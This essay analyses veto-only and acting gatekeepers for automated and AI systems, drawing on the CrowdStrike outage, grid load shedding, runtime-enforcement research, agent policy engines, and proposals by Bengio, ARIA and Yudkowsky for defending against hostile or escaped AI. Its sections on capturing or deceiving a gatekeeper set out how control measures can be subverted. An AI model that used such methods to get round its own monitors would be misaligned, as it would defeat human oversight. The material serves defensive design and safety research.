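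Before the impact, the car needed to brake, so a veto would not have helped. Exponent concluded that the car might have been unable to avoid the woman even if it had reacted to the first collision. Koopman cites another finding from the same analysis, that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided her completely. She was then 21.5 feet ahead and the car was travelling at 18.4 miles per hour. Hard braking at 0.9 g would stop it in about 13 feet, leaving a third of a second for the software and brakes to respond, so Koopman's version is only just possible.

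Making a car quicker to brake also creates risks. Cruise issued another recall in 2024 because its cars could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind (Vehicle Safety Recalls, *Software may cause unexpected braking*, 2024).

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a security program made by CrowdStrike crashed the Windows computers it was protecting. More than 8 million of them went into a loop of restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The program had not raised a false alarm or misjudged a threat.

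CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that part of the company's security software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. From there it can block malicious programs and stop harmful files from reaching the disk. A fault in an ordinary program usually stops only that program, but a fault in the kernel can stop the whole machine.

CrowdStrike regularly sent out small files with new patterns for recognising attacks. One type of pattern had 21 fields, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months, because every earlier pattern accepted anything in the last field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. One of the patterns sent on 19 July required a particular value there. When Windows next reported the kind of event that the pattern covered, the program tried to read a twenty-first value,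 beyond the end of its list, and crashed the machine.

CrowdStrike's validator checked each file before release. It passed the faulty file because it, too, wrongly assumed that the program would supply 21 values. A certificate can fail in a similar way when it is valid in a world model that doesn't match the world. The 12 automated test cases also missed the problem because they all accepted any value in the last field.

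The damage was widespread because CrowdStrike released files of this kind all at once, and customers couldn't decide when to install them. If the company had sent the file to 1 per cent of the affected machines first and watched the results, about 80,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8 million. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases and given customers control over installation. Staging does leave the last machines to receive an update exposed for longer to the attack it is meant to stop.

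A veto-only design would not have prevented the outage. Much of the program's work was already close to a veto, and it crashed while inspecting an event, before deciding whether to block anything. If a machine must wait for a gatekeeper to inspect each event, the gatekeeper can stop the machine by failing. Engineers can instead let events through when the gatekeeper fails, but then an attacker can remove the protection by crashing the gatekeeper. Running unguarded for a few minutes may be better than losing the use of a desktop computer, but it is worse than losing the use of a DNA synthesiser.

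### Capturing and deceiving a gatekeeper

Nobody was attacking the systems in these three cases. An attacker could cause similar failures on purpose by capturing the gatekeeper (controlling what it does) or by deceiving it with false information. Axelsson expected attackers to target detectors themselves more often as detectors spread.

| What the attacker controls | Veto-only gatekeeper | Acting gatekeeper (which can also refuse) |
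|---|---|---|
| The gatekeeper | Can refuse all commands, or only the vital ones | Can also start any action within its authority |
| The gatekeeper and the AI agent | Can carry out any command the agent can send | Can do the same and add the gatekeeper's own actions |
| Only the sensors | Can cause wrong refusals, and wrong approvals if someone proposes a harmful command | Can also cause an unnecessary intervention or suppress a necessary one |

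The main argument for the veto is in the first row. An attacker who captures a veto-only gatekeeper on a power grid can't use it to open breakers. They must also capture the AI controller, or wait for it to propose something harmful. If the chance of losing each system to an attacker is 1 per cent a year and the two are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 1 in 10,000, whereas an attacker needs only one break-in if the gatekeeper can act.

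Independence is a strong assumption, however. If the same company updates both systems, one intrusion at that company may capture both. A single attack may also capture both if they are copies of one AI model with the same weakness.

CrowdStrike's updates show how far such an intrusion could reach. *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (CrowdStrike, 2024) reports that attackers could not have exploited the bug, and that an outside review agreed. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* specifies that they could not have used it to run their own code or gain extra privileges. But someone who wanted only to disable computers would have needed just a harmful update file, so preventing such an attack depends heavily on the company's safeguards against tampering with those files.

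Deceiving an acting gatekeeper may be easier than capturing it. An attacker who can fake an emergency doesn't have to break into the gatekeeper, because the gatekeeper does the damage itself. The false-alarm formula is unreliable here, since f no longer describes random errors. If a gatekeeper cuts off a hospital's network for ten minutes whenever it detects an intrusion, one convincing fake an hour would keep the network down for four hours a day.

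The hospital would probably switch the gatekeeper off, and the attacker could then begin the real attack. Similarly, Axelsson mentions that people in the security business have long known that the best time for burglars to get past an alarm system is during the day, when the guards are used to false alarms. A veto-only gatekeeper is also vulnerable, because staff will look for ways around one that keeps refusing harmless commands.

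The case against the veto is that refusing everything can do as much damage as a strike. In the grid illustration, suppose demand rises by 2 gigawatts over an hour every morning, and automatic reserves can supply 1 gigawatt. A captured gatekeeper refuses every command to bring in more power. The reserves run out after half an hour and, with no other response, the frequency falls to 48.8 Hz about two minutes later. A captured gatekeeper that can act could black out the grid immediately, but customers would lose power either way.

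An attacker who controls the gatekeeper and can make a power station fail also needs to refuse only one command, the controller's attempt to disconnect customers. The grid then has 4.8 seconds before it fails. The gatekeeper can behave perfectly until that refusal, and investigators might later mistake the refusal for excessive caution, whereas breakers that open without a reason are hard to overlook.

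Some actions cause damage that is difficult to cause by refusing. An attacker who controls the breakers can wreck a generator by connecting it out of step with the grid, and a replacement may take months to arrive. But refusals can also have permanent effects. The fuel at Fukushima would also have melted if the pumps had been working but a captured gatekeeper had refused every command to start them.

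The strongest argument for the veto is probably that it gives people time. In the morning example, operators have about half an hour to notice the refusals and take the gatekeeper out of the circuit. The attack fails if this takes ten minutes, but succeeds if it takes an hour, or if the attacker strikes thousands of sites at once and there are too few engineers to visit them. A switch that bypasses the gatekeeper shortens the delay, but operators then have to protect the switch, because an attacker who reaches it can remove the veto without capturing the gatekeeper.

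## Mandates between refusal and free action

A gatekeeper that can open any breaker on a grid is more dangerous under an attacker's control than one that can only refuse. But engineers can grant only part of that power. For instance, they can let a gatekeeper disconnect customers but not connect generators, or let it act for at most ten minutes.

### Describing a mandate event by event

To describe such a mandate precisely, engineers have to state for every event whether the gatekeeper can stop it and whether it can start it. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, sort events into four classes on this basis. A monitor can only watch an observable event. It can block a suppressible event but not start one. Sending an email is one of their examples. With an insertable event it is the other way round: the monitor can start it but not block it. A controllable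 event is one that the monitor can both start and block. (Basin and colleagues had used "controllable" for anything a monitor can block.)

A monitor that can suppress every event can enforce exactly the safety properties, as Schneider found. If it can only observe events, the only rules it can enforce are those that no sequence of events could break. Khoury and Hallé also prove that giving the monitor more power over an event never makes an enforceable rule unenforceable.

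The classes are one of three parts of a usable specification. In their work on European privacy law, *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024) ask for a list of events with their meanings, the monitor's capabilities for each event, and a policy. They insist that the monitor actually have these capabilities. An application can make its use of personal data suppressible by asking the monitor before each use, and make erasure insertable by giving the monitor an interface that deletes records. On a power grid, engineers who mark "disconnect customers" as insertable have to wire the gatekeeper to the breakers.

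For the grid example, the capabilities might look like this:

| Event | Veto-only gatekeeper | Acting gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|
| A power station fails | observable | observable |
| A second passes | observable | observable |
| Batteries start charging | suppressible | suppressible |
| Breakers disconnect customers | suppressible | controllable |
| Breakers reconnect customers | suppressible | suppressible |
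| An alarm sounds in the control room | observable | insertable |

The rules a gatekeeper can enforce depend on which events it can suppress or cause. Hublet, Lima and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* that a monitor can enforce "whenever A happens, B happens" only if it can suppress A or cause B. The same holds when B has a deadline, since a monitor that can cause B can do so just before time runs out.

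| Rule | Veto-only gatekeeper | Acting gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|
| No charging for a minute after a station fails | can enforce it | can enforce it |
| An alarm within a second of a failure | cannot | can enforce it |
| A gigawatt of customers off within four seconds of losing a gigawatt | cannot | can enforce it |
| Every disconnected customer back on within an hour | only by blocking all disconnections | only by blocking all disconnections |
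| No station fails during the evening peak | cannot | cannot |

The acting gatekeeper can enforce the four-second rule and the one-hour rule separately, but not together. After a failure it has to disconnect customers, and it cannot reconnect them. Engineers therefore have to test the whole set of rules at once. Here they could solve the problem by letting the gatekeeper insert reconnection commands too.

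The table can also show where a gatekeeper has more power than it needs. To meet the four-second rule, it has to be able to start a disconnection but not to block one. If disconnection is only insertable, a captured gatekeeper can't refuse the controller's attempt to save the grid. In the previous section, that one refusal was enough for an attack. But the gatekeeper also can't stop the controller from disconnecting customers needlessly. Khoury and Hallé found that more control never hurts, but their model doesn't include the possibility that someone captures the monitor.

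Hublet and colleagues' tool, EnfGuard, keeps a queue of pending duties and their deadlines. It handled between 1,000 and 10,000 events a second on their benchmarks, which is fast enough for many real systems. No algorithm can decide for every rule in its language whether a monitor could enforce it, so EnfGuard relies on a restricted form of rule that guarantees enforceability. Like other proofs about gatekeepers, this guarantee covers only the commands the tool issues, so it doesn't ensure that those commands have the intended effect.

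### Duties in policy engines for AI agents

Many companies now put a policy engine between an AI agent and its tools. This program runs outside the language model and checks each action against written rules before the action takes effect. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) reports that common engines, such as Cedar and those that use the language Rego, can permit or deny an action but have no built-in way to express a duty. If a rule requires an agent to log each access to a dataset within 60 seconds, the rule's author has to write a separate check for the log entry and link it to the rule by hand.

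Joshi and colleagues built a prototype, AgenticRei, that treats duties as part of the policy. In one example, an agent may install software on a company's computers but must then notify the head of information security. The engine permits the installation, attaches the duty to the result it returns to the agent, and records a deadline. If the deadline passes without a notification, the engine alerts someone. A policy can also waive duties, as in another example where an agent must report large payments to the authorities unless the recipient is legally exempt.

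The engine always issues the duty, but the agent still has to carry it out. In the table's terms, the notification is observable but not insertable, so the engine can't guarantee it. To fix this, the engine could send the notification itself when the deadline approaches, as EnfGuard would, but this works only for duties that a simple program can perform. Alternatively, the policy could require the notification before the installation, which turns the duty into a condition that a veto can enforce, but this works only for duties that can sensibly come first.

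In these examples, every duty follows from an action that the engine has permitted. A power-station failure is not such an action, so a duty to respond to it would need a different trigger. The engine also refuses whenever it fails internally, for example because of a timeout or a missing rule, which suits software installations better than emergencies.

In preliminary tests on a single machine, Joshi and colleagues measured less than 10 milliseconds per decision. Their prototype only simulates the checking of credentials, and they have not yet connected it to agent software in commercial use. They describe how companies gradually relax an agent's limits until it has far more authority than anyone deliberately gave it. AgenticRei would already be useful for partial mandates because the payment size above which an agent needs approval is part of the policy, so auditors can trace any increase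 as a policy change.

### A list of actions certified in advance

Four partial mandates would each handle the emergency in the earlier example differently. The grid has no reserves and has just lost 1 gigawatt, so the frequency will fall to its limit of 48.8 Hz in 4.8 seconds.

The simplest mandate is a short list of actions, each with a condition. Suppose the gatekeeper may disconnect two blocks of customers, each drawing 500 megawatts (MW), the first when the frequency falls to 49.6 Hz and the second at 49.3 Hz. The relays and breakers take 0.2 seconds to act.

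| Time after the failure | Frequency | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 s | 49.60 Hz | The frequency reaches the first threshold |
| 1.8 s | 49.55 Hz | The first block goes off, and the fall slows to 0.125 Hz per second |
| 3.8 s | 49.30 Hz | The frequency reaches the second threshold |
| 4.0 s | 49.28 Hz | The second block goes off, and the fall stops |

The gatekeeper does not need to determine what went wrong or how much power is missing. If the grid had lost only 500 MW, the first block would have been enough to keep the frequency from reaching the second threshold.

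However, large steps match the loss poorly. If the grid loses 600 MW, the first block leaves a shortfall of 100 MW and the frequency keeps falling slowly. When the gatekeeper disconnects the second block, the grid has a surplus of 400 MW, and the frequency rises by 0.1 Hz per second until generators reduce their output. Steps of 100 MW would keep the surplus below 100 MW. If the grid loses 2 gigawatts, the gatekeeper uses up its list after 1.7 seconds, and the frequency reaches the limit 1.7 seconds later.

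Engineers can examine a list like this thoroughly before they install it, because two blocks allow only four combinations of on and off, so nothing needs checking during the emergency. An attacker who captures the gatekeeper but can't change the list can disconnect a gigawatt of customers and nobody else. Lanotte and colleagues don't allow their monitors to be reconfigured during operation. They base the monitors' rules on the physics of the plant, so that engineers can update the controller's software without changing the monitors.

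### Load shedding on real grids

Grid operators have long used lists of this kind, under the name of under-frequency load shedding. Relays in substations measure the frequency and disconnect whole districts when it falls too low. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017), which Britain kept in its own law after leaving the EU, set these requirements for the region's grids as of the end of 2020:

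| Grid | Disconnection starts at | Final level | Minimum number of steps | Largest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Europe | 49.0 Hz (5% of demand) | 48.0 Hz (45%) | 6 | 10% |
| Great Britain | 48.8 Hz (5%) | 48.0 Hz (50%) | 4 | 10% |
| Ireland | 48.85 Hz (6%) | 48.5 Hz (60%) | 6 | 12% |
| Nordic countries | 48.7–48.8 Hz (5%) | 48.0 Hz (30%) | 2 | 15% |

The limit in the illustration, 48.8 Hz, is therefore where the British relays start to disconnect people. The target share of demand to disconnect rises in a straight line between the first and last levels. At 48.4 Hz, for instance, Britain should have disconnected 27.5 per cent of demand, give or take 10 percentage points. The relays must respond within 150 milliseconds. On 9 August 2019, they carried out the first step, and the rest of the grid stayed up.

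The law also limits when and how operators may use this power. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* first requires milder measures, in which generators raise their output if the frequency is falling slowly enough to allow it, and storage plants that are drawing power switch to supplying it or disconnect. Operators must avoid adding deliberate delay to the relays. They must also keep as many generators connected as they can, especially those that provide inertia, and limit the risk of overloaded lines or abnormal voltages.

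The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, describes the relays as a last resort in *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*. Planners must show in simulations that their scheme can handle a shortfall of up to 25 per cent of demand without the frequency falling too low or, after the disconnections, rising too high. They must repeat the simulations at least every five years and review the scheme's performance within a year of certain real events. Where the scheme calls for it, other equipment must switch automatically to keep the voltage from rising once customers are disconnected, a side effect that the Iberian blackout showed is worth planning for.

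TRC Companies' *NERC Recommends Approaches for Underfrequency Load Shedding Programs*, a consultancy's summary, explains that planners limit false alarms by setting the thresholds below the frequency dip they expect from the largest likely failures. On American grids, which run at 60 Hz, the first step of load shedding typically comes between 59.5 and 59.3 Hz. NERC has a stricter standard for the north-east, where planners also set "inhibit thresholds", for example for voltage or current, that can hold the relays back, so even this simple acting device contains a small veto. The owners must report every year how much demand each step would remove, since a district's consumption changes.

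The evidence for these schemes comes from simulation and long experience, so it is weaker than a proof but covers real equipment. The schemes protect only against listed dangers. In Spain, for example, the relays worked correctly but could not stop a rise in voltage.

### Authority that expires

A gatekeeper could have more freedom to choose its actions if none of them lasted long. Suppose it may disconnect any customers, up to a total of one gigawatt, but the breakers close again after ten minutes unless a person extends the disconnection. In the emergency, it opens the breakers after two seconds, and the frequency stops falling at 49.5 Hz.

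Ten minutes later the breakers close. If another power station has replaced the lost gigawatt by then, the customers get their power back and nothing else happens. Otherwise the frequency starts falling again and reaches the limit after 2.8 seconds. The expiry has therefore created a new deadline, and meeting it depends on how quickly people can find a gigawatt. Reconnecting the customers in blocks of 100 MW would be safer. If the first block were too much, the frequency would take 28 seconds to reach the limit, leaving time to disconnect the block again.

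A false alarm now cuts at most a gigawatt of supply for ten minutes, or about 167 megawatt-hours. Under the previous section's rule for uncertain alarms, a gatekeeper can act on weaker evidence when its mistakes do little harm. But the limit has to cover repeated actions, which Boeing's limit on MCAS did not. A gatekeeper that can disconnect customers for ten minutes, pause for five and start again could keep them without power for 16 hours a day. One disconnection a day without human approval would be a reasonable limit.

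The timer also has to be outside the gatekeeper, ideally in the breakers, because a captured gatekeeper would ignore its own timer. In the event table's terms, the gatekeeper can insert a disconnection but cannot suppress the reconnection that follows.

### Waiting for a human release

A gatekeeper could also detect the failure and prepare a response, then wait for a person to approve it. If the operator takes 30 seconds to read the message and decide, approval comes too late for the grid in the illustration, which reaches its limit after 4.8 seconds. For the frequency to stay above 48.8 Hz for 30 seconds, it must fall by no more than 0.04 Hz per second, so the grid could lose at most 160 MW.

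People could instead give their approval in advance. Before a storm, an operator might permit the gatekeeper to disconnect customers at any time in the next six hours. It could then respond in two seconds, but during those six hours it would pose all the risks of a gatekeeper that can act.

European grid operators divide the work by speed. Relays respond to falling frequency, while staff decide on disconnections to relieve overloaded lines or low voltage, or to cover an expected shortage. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* requires the operator to report on each such manual disconnection within 30 days, including its reasons and effects. AgenticRei also has a form of human release, in which an agent may make a large payment only if it presents an approval from an authority named in the policy.

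### The malware removals of 2021 and 2025

Courts have authorized protective actions on computers whose owners had not asked for help. In early 2021, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program that runs email servers, and left many machines with "web shells", small files that let an intruder send commands to a server remotely. Weeks after Microsoft published a fix, hundreds of servers in the United States still had web shells on them.

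In April 2021, a federal court in Texas permitted the FBI to copy these web shells as evidence and delete them. The FBI sent a command through the web shell on each server to delete only that file, identified by its location. According to the US Department of Justice, the operation covered the remaining web shells of one early group of hackers. The FBI did not search for or remove other malware. It also did not repair the flaws in Exchange, so hackers could have used them to break into a cleaned server again. The FBI tried to inform the owners afterwards.

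In January 2025, the Department of Justice announced an operation against PlugX, malware that it said a group of hackers had used on behalf of the Chinese government. French police and the security company Sekoia had found a way to send infected machines a command that made PlugX delete itself. The FBI tested the command and concluded that it did not affect the computers' legitimate functions or collect the contents of their files. It then obtained nine warrants in Pennsylvania, the first in August 2024, and removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. The last warrant expired on 3 January 2025. Owners received notice through their internet providers.

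Both mandates required a human to release the action, fixed in advance what that action would be, and set an expiry date. The court approved one command against one kind of malware, so choosing the wrong target could do only limited harm. The narrow scope also left the servers in the 2021 case exposed to the next intruder. A broader warrant could have let the FBI install Microsoft's fix, but an update is much more likely than deleting one file to break something on a server the FBI knows little about.

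These operations took weeks or months. That was acceptable for malware that had already been on the machines for a long time, but it would be useless against an attack that does its damage in an hour. A court could in principle approve a type of action in advance, as the grid operator does before the storm, but it would have to describe the targets without knowing them.

### A defender behind a verifier

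In the last design, an AI defender proposes protective actions, and a veto-only verifier must certify each one before it takes effect. This check means nobody has to trust the defender, so it can be as clever and opaque as its makers like.

Let D(s) be the command that the defender proposes in situation s. The system then carries out

D(s), if the verifier certifies it in time, and otherwise nothing.

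A command "adds harm" if, in some case that the world model allows, it leads to harm to someone who would have been unharmed if the system had sent no further commands. The verifier certifies a command only if it has a proof that the command adds no harm. Sending nothing adds no harm by definition, so the system adds no harm whether it sends a certified command or sends nothing.

The guarantee extends to a series of commands. A person who would be unharmed if the system did nothing is also unharmed if it sends the first certified command and then stops. The same reasoning then applies to each later command in turn. The argument assumes only that D's role is to propose commands, so it holds whether the defender is brilliant, proposes commands at random, has been captured by an attacker, or has crashed and proposes nothing.

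For the same reason, the guarantee does not ensure that the grid is protected. If the defender has crashed, the frequency reaches 48.8 Hz after 4.8 seconds and the certificate remains valid. The grid survives only if the defender finds a good response and the verifier certifies it in time. If the defender finds one in 90 per cent of emergencies, and the verifier certifies it in time in 80 per cent of those, the design protects the grid in 72 per cent of emergencies.

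In the earlier timing budget, detection took 0.5 seconds and the breakers 0.3. If the defender also needs 1 second to plan a response, 3 seconds are left for the check. If the check takes 1 second, the customers are disconnected after 2.8 seconds, at 49.3 Hz. But if the verifier rejects the first plan, a second round of planning and checking takes another 2 seconds, and the breakers open just as the frequency reaches its limit. With a check of 0.4 seconds, the defender would have time for a second attempt but not a third.

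Since the guarantee doesn't depend on the defender, operators could run several. If two defenders each find a response in 90 per cent of emergencies, and fail independently, at least one would find a response in 99 per cent. The share of emergencies in which a response is found and verified in time would rise only from 72 to 79 per cent, because the verifier would still be too slow in a fifth of cases.

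The no-harm proof evaluates each command as if the defender stopped immediately afterwards, so it rules out the first step of some repairs, just as it would rule out a surgeon's first incision. The defender has to submit such a repair as a single plan, and the system has to carry it out as a unit. The proof also requires zero added harm. If the specification tolerated a small chance of harm from each command, the risks would add up as they did with the δ-shields, and the verifier would have to track the total. If the verifier reads the same sensors as the defender, one false reading may cause it to classify disconnecting customers who use a gigawatt of power as harmless because they are supposedly about to lose power anyway.

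Operators can add a certified list as a backup to this design. Suppose relays disconnect a gigawatt of demand if the frequency falls to 49.2 Hz. If the defender's plan takes effect at 49.3 Hz, the frequency never reaches that threshold and the relays don't act. If the defender fails, the relays act after 3.2 seconds, and the customers are disconnected 0.2 seconds later, at 49.15 Hz. The defender and the relays don't need to communicate, because the frequency reaches the relays' threshold only if the defender fails. The relays bring back the risk of an unnecessary disconnection, but only for the customers on their list.

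### The four designs compared

The times refer to the loss of one gigawatt in the illustration.

| Design | What is guaranteed | What is protected | Response time | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified list | The gatekeeper disconnects only the listed blocks | The grid, against losses of up to a gigawatt | 1.8 s for the first block, 4.0 s for the second | A false reading cuts off a gigawatt until someone reconnects it, or the loss exceeds the list |
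| Expiring authority | No disconnection lasts more than ten minutes without approval | The grid, if a replacement gigawatt arrives within ten minutes | 2 s | The breakers close too early and the frequency falls again |
| Human release | Nothing happens without a person's approval | The grid, against losses of up to about 160 MW | 30 s, which is too late | The grid fails while the operator is still reading |
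| Defender behind a verifier | No certified command adds harm, within the world model | Whatever the defender can solve and the verifier can certify in time | 2.8 s with a one-second check | The defender proposes nothing useful and the grid fails, or a certified command does harm that the model left out |

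## Whether refusals could defend society against hostile AI

Each of those four designs protects a system whose owner has installed a gatekeeper. Some researchers also hope to protect whole societies from hostile AI, including AI run by criminals or foreign governments and AI that has escaped its developers' control. The people running a hostile AI have no reason to put a gatekeeper in front of it.

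### Three proposals and the power each needs

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed active shields, which are systems that watch for attacks on a society and counter them. He expected people to build bacteria-sized machines that could copy themselves, and he feared that dangerous ones would spread like an infection. He compared his shield to white blood cells, and he wanted built-in constraints to limit or prevent its use for offence. Because a shield would face intelligent opponents as well as accidents, he suggested developing it by running both sides of an arms race in the laboratory. Such a shield needs authority to act, because nobody would submit a dangerous self-copying machine to it for approval.

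ARIA's 2024 plan combined a restriction on everyone with an active defence. Dalrymple hoped to persuade the world's main AI powers to use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Those systems would eventually help defend humanity against rogue AIs until the risk became acceptable. He thought the powers might agree if that took less than 15 years and the restricted systems meanwhile earned more than 5 per cent of what unconstrained AI could.

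A rough calculation with invented figures shows why the length of the wait matters. Suppose unconstrained AI yields 100 units a year for 50 years, or 5,000 in total, unless it causes a catastrophe that destroys all of this value. The restricted path yields 5 units a year for 15 years and 100 a year after that, or 3,575 in total. A country that cares only about the total should accept the restriction if it puts the chance of catastrophe above 28.5 per cent. If the wait lasts 30 years, the restricted path yields only 2,150 units and the threshold rises to 57 per cent. The calculation assumes that other countries keep the agreement. A country that expects its rivals to break the agreement would, by joining, give up income and avoid little of the risk.

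The third proposal needs only the power to veto actions. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events but has no goals of its own, and in 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. One intended use is as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and the guardrail would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit.

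### A bound on the risk of a single action

A guardrail of this kind is only as good as its estimate, and several theories of how the world works may fit the same evidence. Bengio and colleagues studied this problem in a 2024 paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*

Suppose the guardrail is considering two theories. On the evidence so far, theory A has a probability of 90 per cent and theory B has 10 per cent. If A is true, a proposed action has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm. If B is true, the chance is 20 per cent. The average risk is

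0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%.

If B is true, the average understates the danger almost tenfold. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for a limit on the risk under the true theory, whichever that is, by searching for theories that are cautious but still plausible.

To decide which theories count as plausible, the guardrail can rely on a fact about Bayesian updating. Evidence may mislead it for a while, but it is unlikely ever to push the true theory's probability very far below where it started. For any small number δ, the chance is at least 1 − δ that

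probability of the true theory now ≥ δ × its probability at the start

at every moment, however long the guardrail keeps learning. The guardrail can therefore keep every theory that satisfies this inequality and use the highest risk that any of them predicts.

Suppose both theories in the example start at 50 per cent and δ is 1 per cent. The guardrail then keeps a theory as long as its probability is at least 0.5 per cent. Theory B is still at 10 per cent, so the guardrail counts the risk as 20 per cent and blocks the action under any reasonable limit. If further evidence lowers B to 0.3 per cent, the guardrail can drop it, count the risk as 0.1 per cent and let the action through. The chance that it ever drops the true theory is at most 1 per cent.

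This result assumes that the true theory is on the list from the start and that the guardrail updates its probabilities exactly, which no computer could do for a realistic range of theories. A long list also makes the guardrail extremely cautious. With a million theories that start out equally likely, the guardrail can't drop a theory until that theory's probability falls below 1 in 100 million, so a far-fetched theory that predicts disaster can block a harmless action for a long time. As with the δ-shields, limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk.

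### An attacker that never asks for permission

Even a perfect guardrail that can only refuse would not restrain agents whose owners don't use it. In *The second system problem*, the blogger Dynomight imagines that a careful developer builds an AI that would never hurt anyone, and then a careless developer builds another that kills everybody. If AI is dangerous by default, people need to know how to build a safe one and also have to deal with everyone who builds an unsafe one.

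A guardrail that only some companies install works much better against accidents than against attackers. Suppose 98 of 100 companies that run powerful agents install Bengio's guardrail. If all 100 are equally likely to cause an accident, the guardrails can prevent up to 98 per cent of accidents. But a criminal will use an agent from one of the other two companies, or run one on his own computers.

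One reply is to build an AI guardian that protects people from other AIs. Dynomight objects that the usual ways of making an AI safe would also make the guardian lose. An attacker without such limits would outsmart a guardian with limited abilities. A guardian that only follows orders would lose to an AI that pursues goals independently, and one that only answers questions couldn't beat an agent even at the computer game StarCraft. A guardian cut off from the outside world couldn't stop the theft of nuclear launch codes.

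These comparisons assume that the attacker is at least roughly as capable as the guardian and has similar resources. A limited guardian could still win if it had a thousand times the computing power, or if it only had to defend a network that engineers had spent years preparing. Dynomight allows for the first possibility, a guardian so far ahead that no other AI can catch up. But somebody would have to maintain that lead indefinitely while competitors without safety restrictions tried to close it.

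### Yudkowsky's argument against weak defenders

In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that whoever first builds a powerful, safe AI must use it for a "pivotal act", one large enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He uses destroying all the world's graphics processors, the chips AI runs on, as a stand-in for such an act, though he doesn't propose it as the actual plan.

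Yudkowsky argues that no pivotal act can be done with an AI too weak to be dangerous, though many people would like one. Stopping every laboratory and government on Earth from building dangerous AI takes a great deal of power, and any system with that much power could also do great harm. If a weak system were enough, people could probably do the job today.

The argument applies directly to veto-only gatekeepers, because much of their safety comes from how little they can do. Yudkowsky extends it to checking an AI's proposals before using them. He claims that if a powerful AI's plan would save the world, people could not check it well enough to carry it out safely. If he is right, the earlier design in which a verifier vets a defender's commands would also fail at this scale.

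Proof certificates weaken this second argument somewhat, because a small program can check a proof too long for any person to follow. But people would still have to write the specification. A requirement that a grid's frequency stay above 48.8 Hz is fairly clear, while "prevent all dangerous AI without harming anyone" would need definitions of danger, harm and prevention that cover the whole world.

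Yudkowsky's argument also doesn't rule out a defender that is both powerful and safe. Drexler meant his built-in constraints to make such a defender possible. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to make such constraints hold in an AI much more intelligent than its makers, but this is a separate claim that needs its own support.

His argument is strongest if a single intervention has to stop every dangerous AI. Refusals could play a larger part if every AI had to pass through a gate, or if most attacks did so little damage that nobody needed to stop the attacker.

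### Gates that everyone has to pass

Training the largest AI models takes many thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Governments could require that these chips run large training jobs only under licence, and that every DNA synthesiser refuse dangerous sequences. Both measures apply the veto to something an attacker needs, so it applies even if the attacker hasn't agreed to any oversight.

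Such a gate must have very few gaps. If 198 of 200 DNA suppliers screen their orders, someone planning an attack needs to find only one of the other two. Controlling access to chips has a further problem. A model usually needs far less computing power to run than to train, so requiring a licence for large training jobs would not stop someone who has stolen a trained model from running it.

Even if the gate itself can only refuse, making it universal also requires people with the authority to find unlicensed chips, inspect data centres and seize equipment from owners who won't cooperate. If the owner is a government, this could mean sanctions or war.

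A universal veto can also do political harm. A government that can refuse computing power to a terrorist can refuse it to an opposition newspaper or to the main competitor of a friendly company, and it doesn't need police to enforce the refusal because the machines won't start.

International agreement would limit such abuses and close more of the gaps. But in the second thesis of ARIA's programme, Ammann judges that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, and focuses instead on strengthening society's resilience.

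### Gates at the target

The programme had begun to change half a year earlier. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He had been about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper workflow, but he now expected ordinary models to soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and moved its £18 million into tools for modelling and verification.

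Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to communicate over dedicated wires, but many of these connections now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them. A firewall is a veto-only gatekeeper of the kind Schneider analysed. The original plan put the gatekeeper between an AI agent and the rest of the world, whereas the firewall sits in front of the target, so it checks commands even from a hostile AI that nobody has certified.

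This answers the central objection for any target with such a gate at every entrance. The answer holds wherever the attacker's AI runs and whoever owns it, because the proof concerns the firewall's own code and what it lets through. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, as a precedent. Its formally verified software, including the small operating-system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter.

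Proofs also have an advantage over other security tools. A proof that a program contains no flaws of a certain kind mainly helps the defender, whereas an AI that finds flaws is about as useful to attackers as to the people trying to repair them. The obstacle has been the work of producing proofs, which has grown steeply with the size of the software. Ammann's programme depends on AI being able to do most of this work, and it has until the end of 2027 to show results.

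Firewalls and verified software would not stop an attacker from persuading an employee to help or releasing a virus. Dynomight discusses an extreme form of hardening, in which a country abandons its cities so that no single nuclear bomb can kill many people. The most powerful American warhead causes heavy damage within about 3 kilometres, an area of 28 square kilometres. That area would hold 1,213 people at the average population density of the mainland United States, and roughly 800,000 at Manhattan's density, which is about 670 times higher. Spreading everyone out would save most of those 800,000, but it would also end city life.

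An intelligent attacker can look for a way round new defences. If a society splits its population into isolated groups of 5 million to contain epidemics, Dynomight suggests, a hostile AI could design a virus that birds carry. This seems a fair objection to any plan that relies on hardening alone. The objection is weaker when attackers aren't vastly more intelligent than the defenders, and in that case a society can start by making the easiest attacks harder. But some dangers, such as an epidemic that has already begun, still require action.

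### The intrusion into Hugging Face

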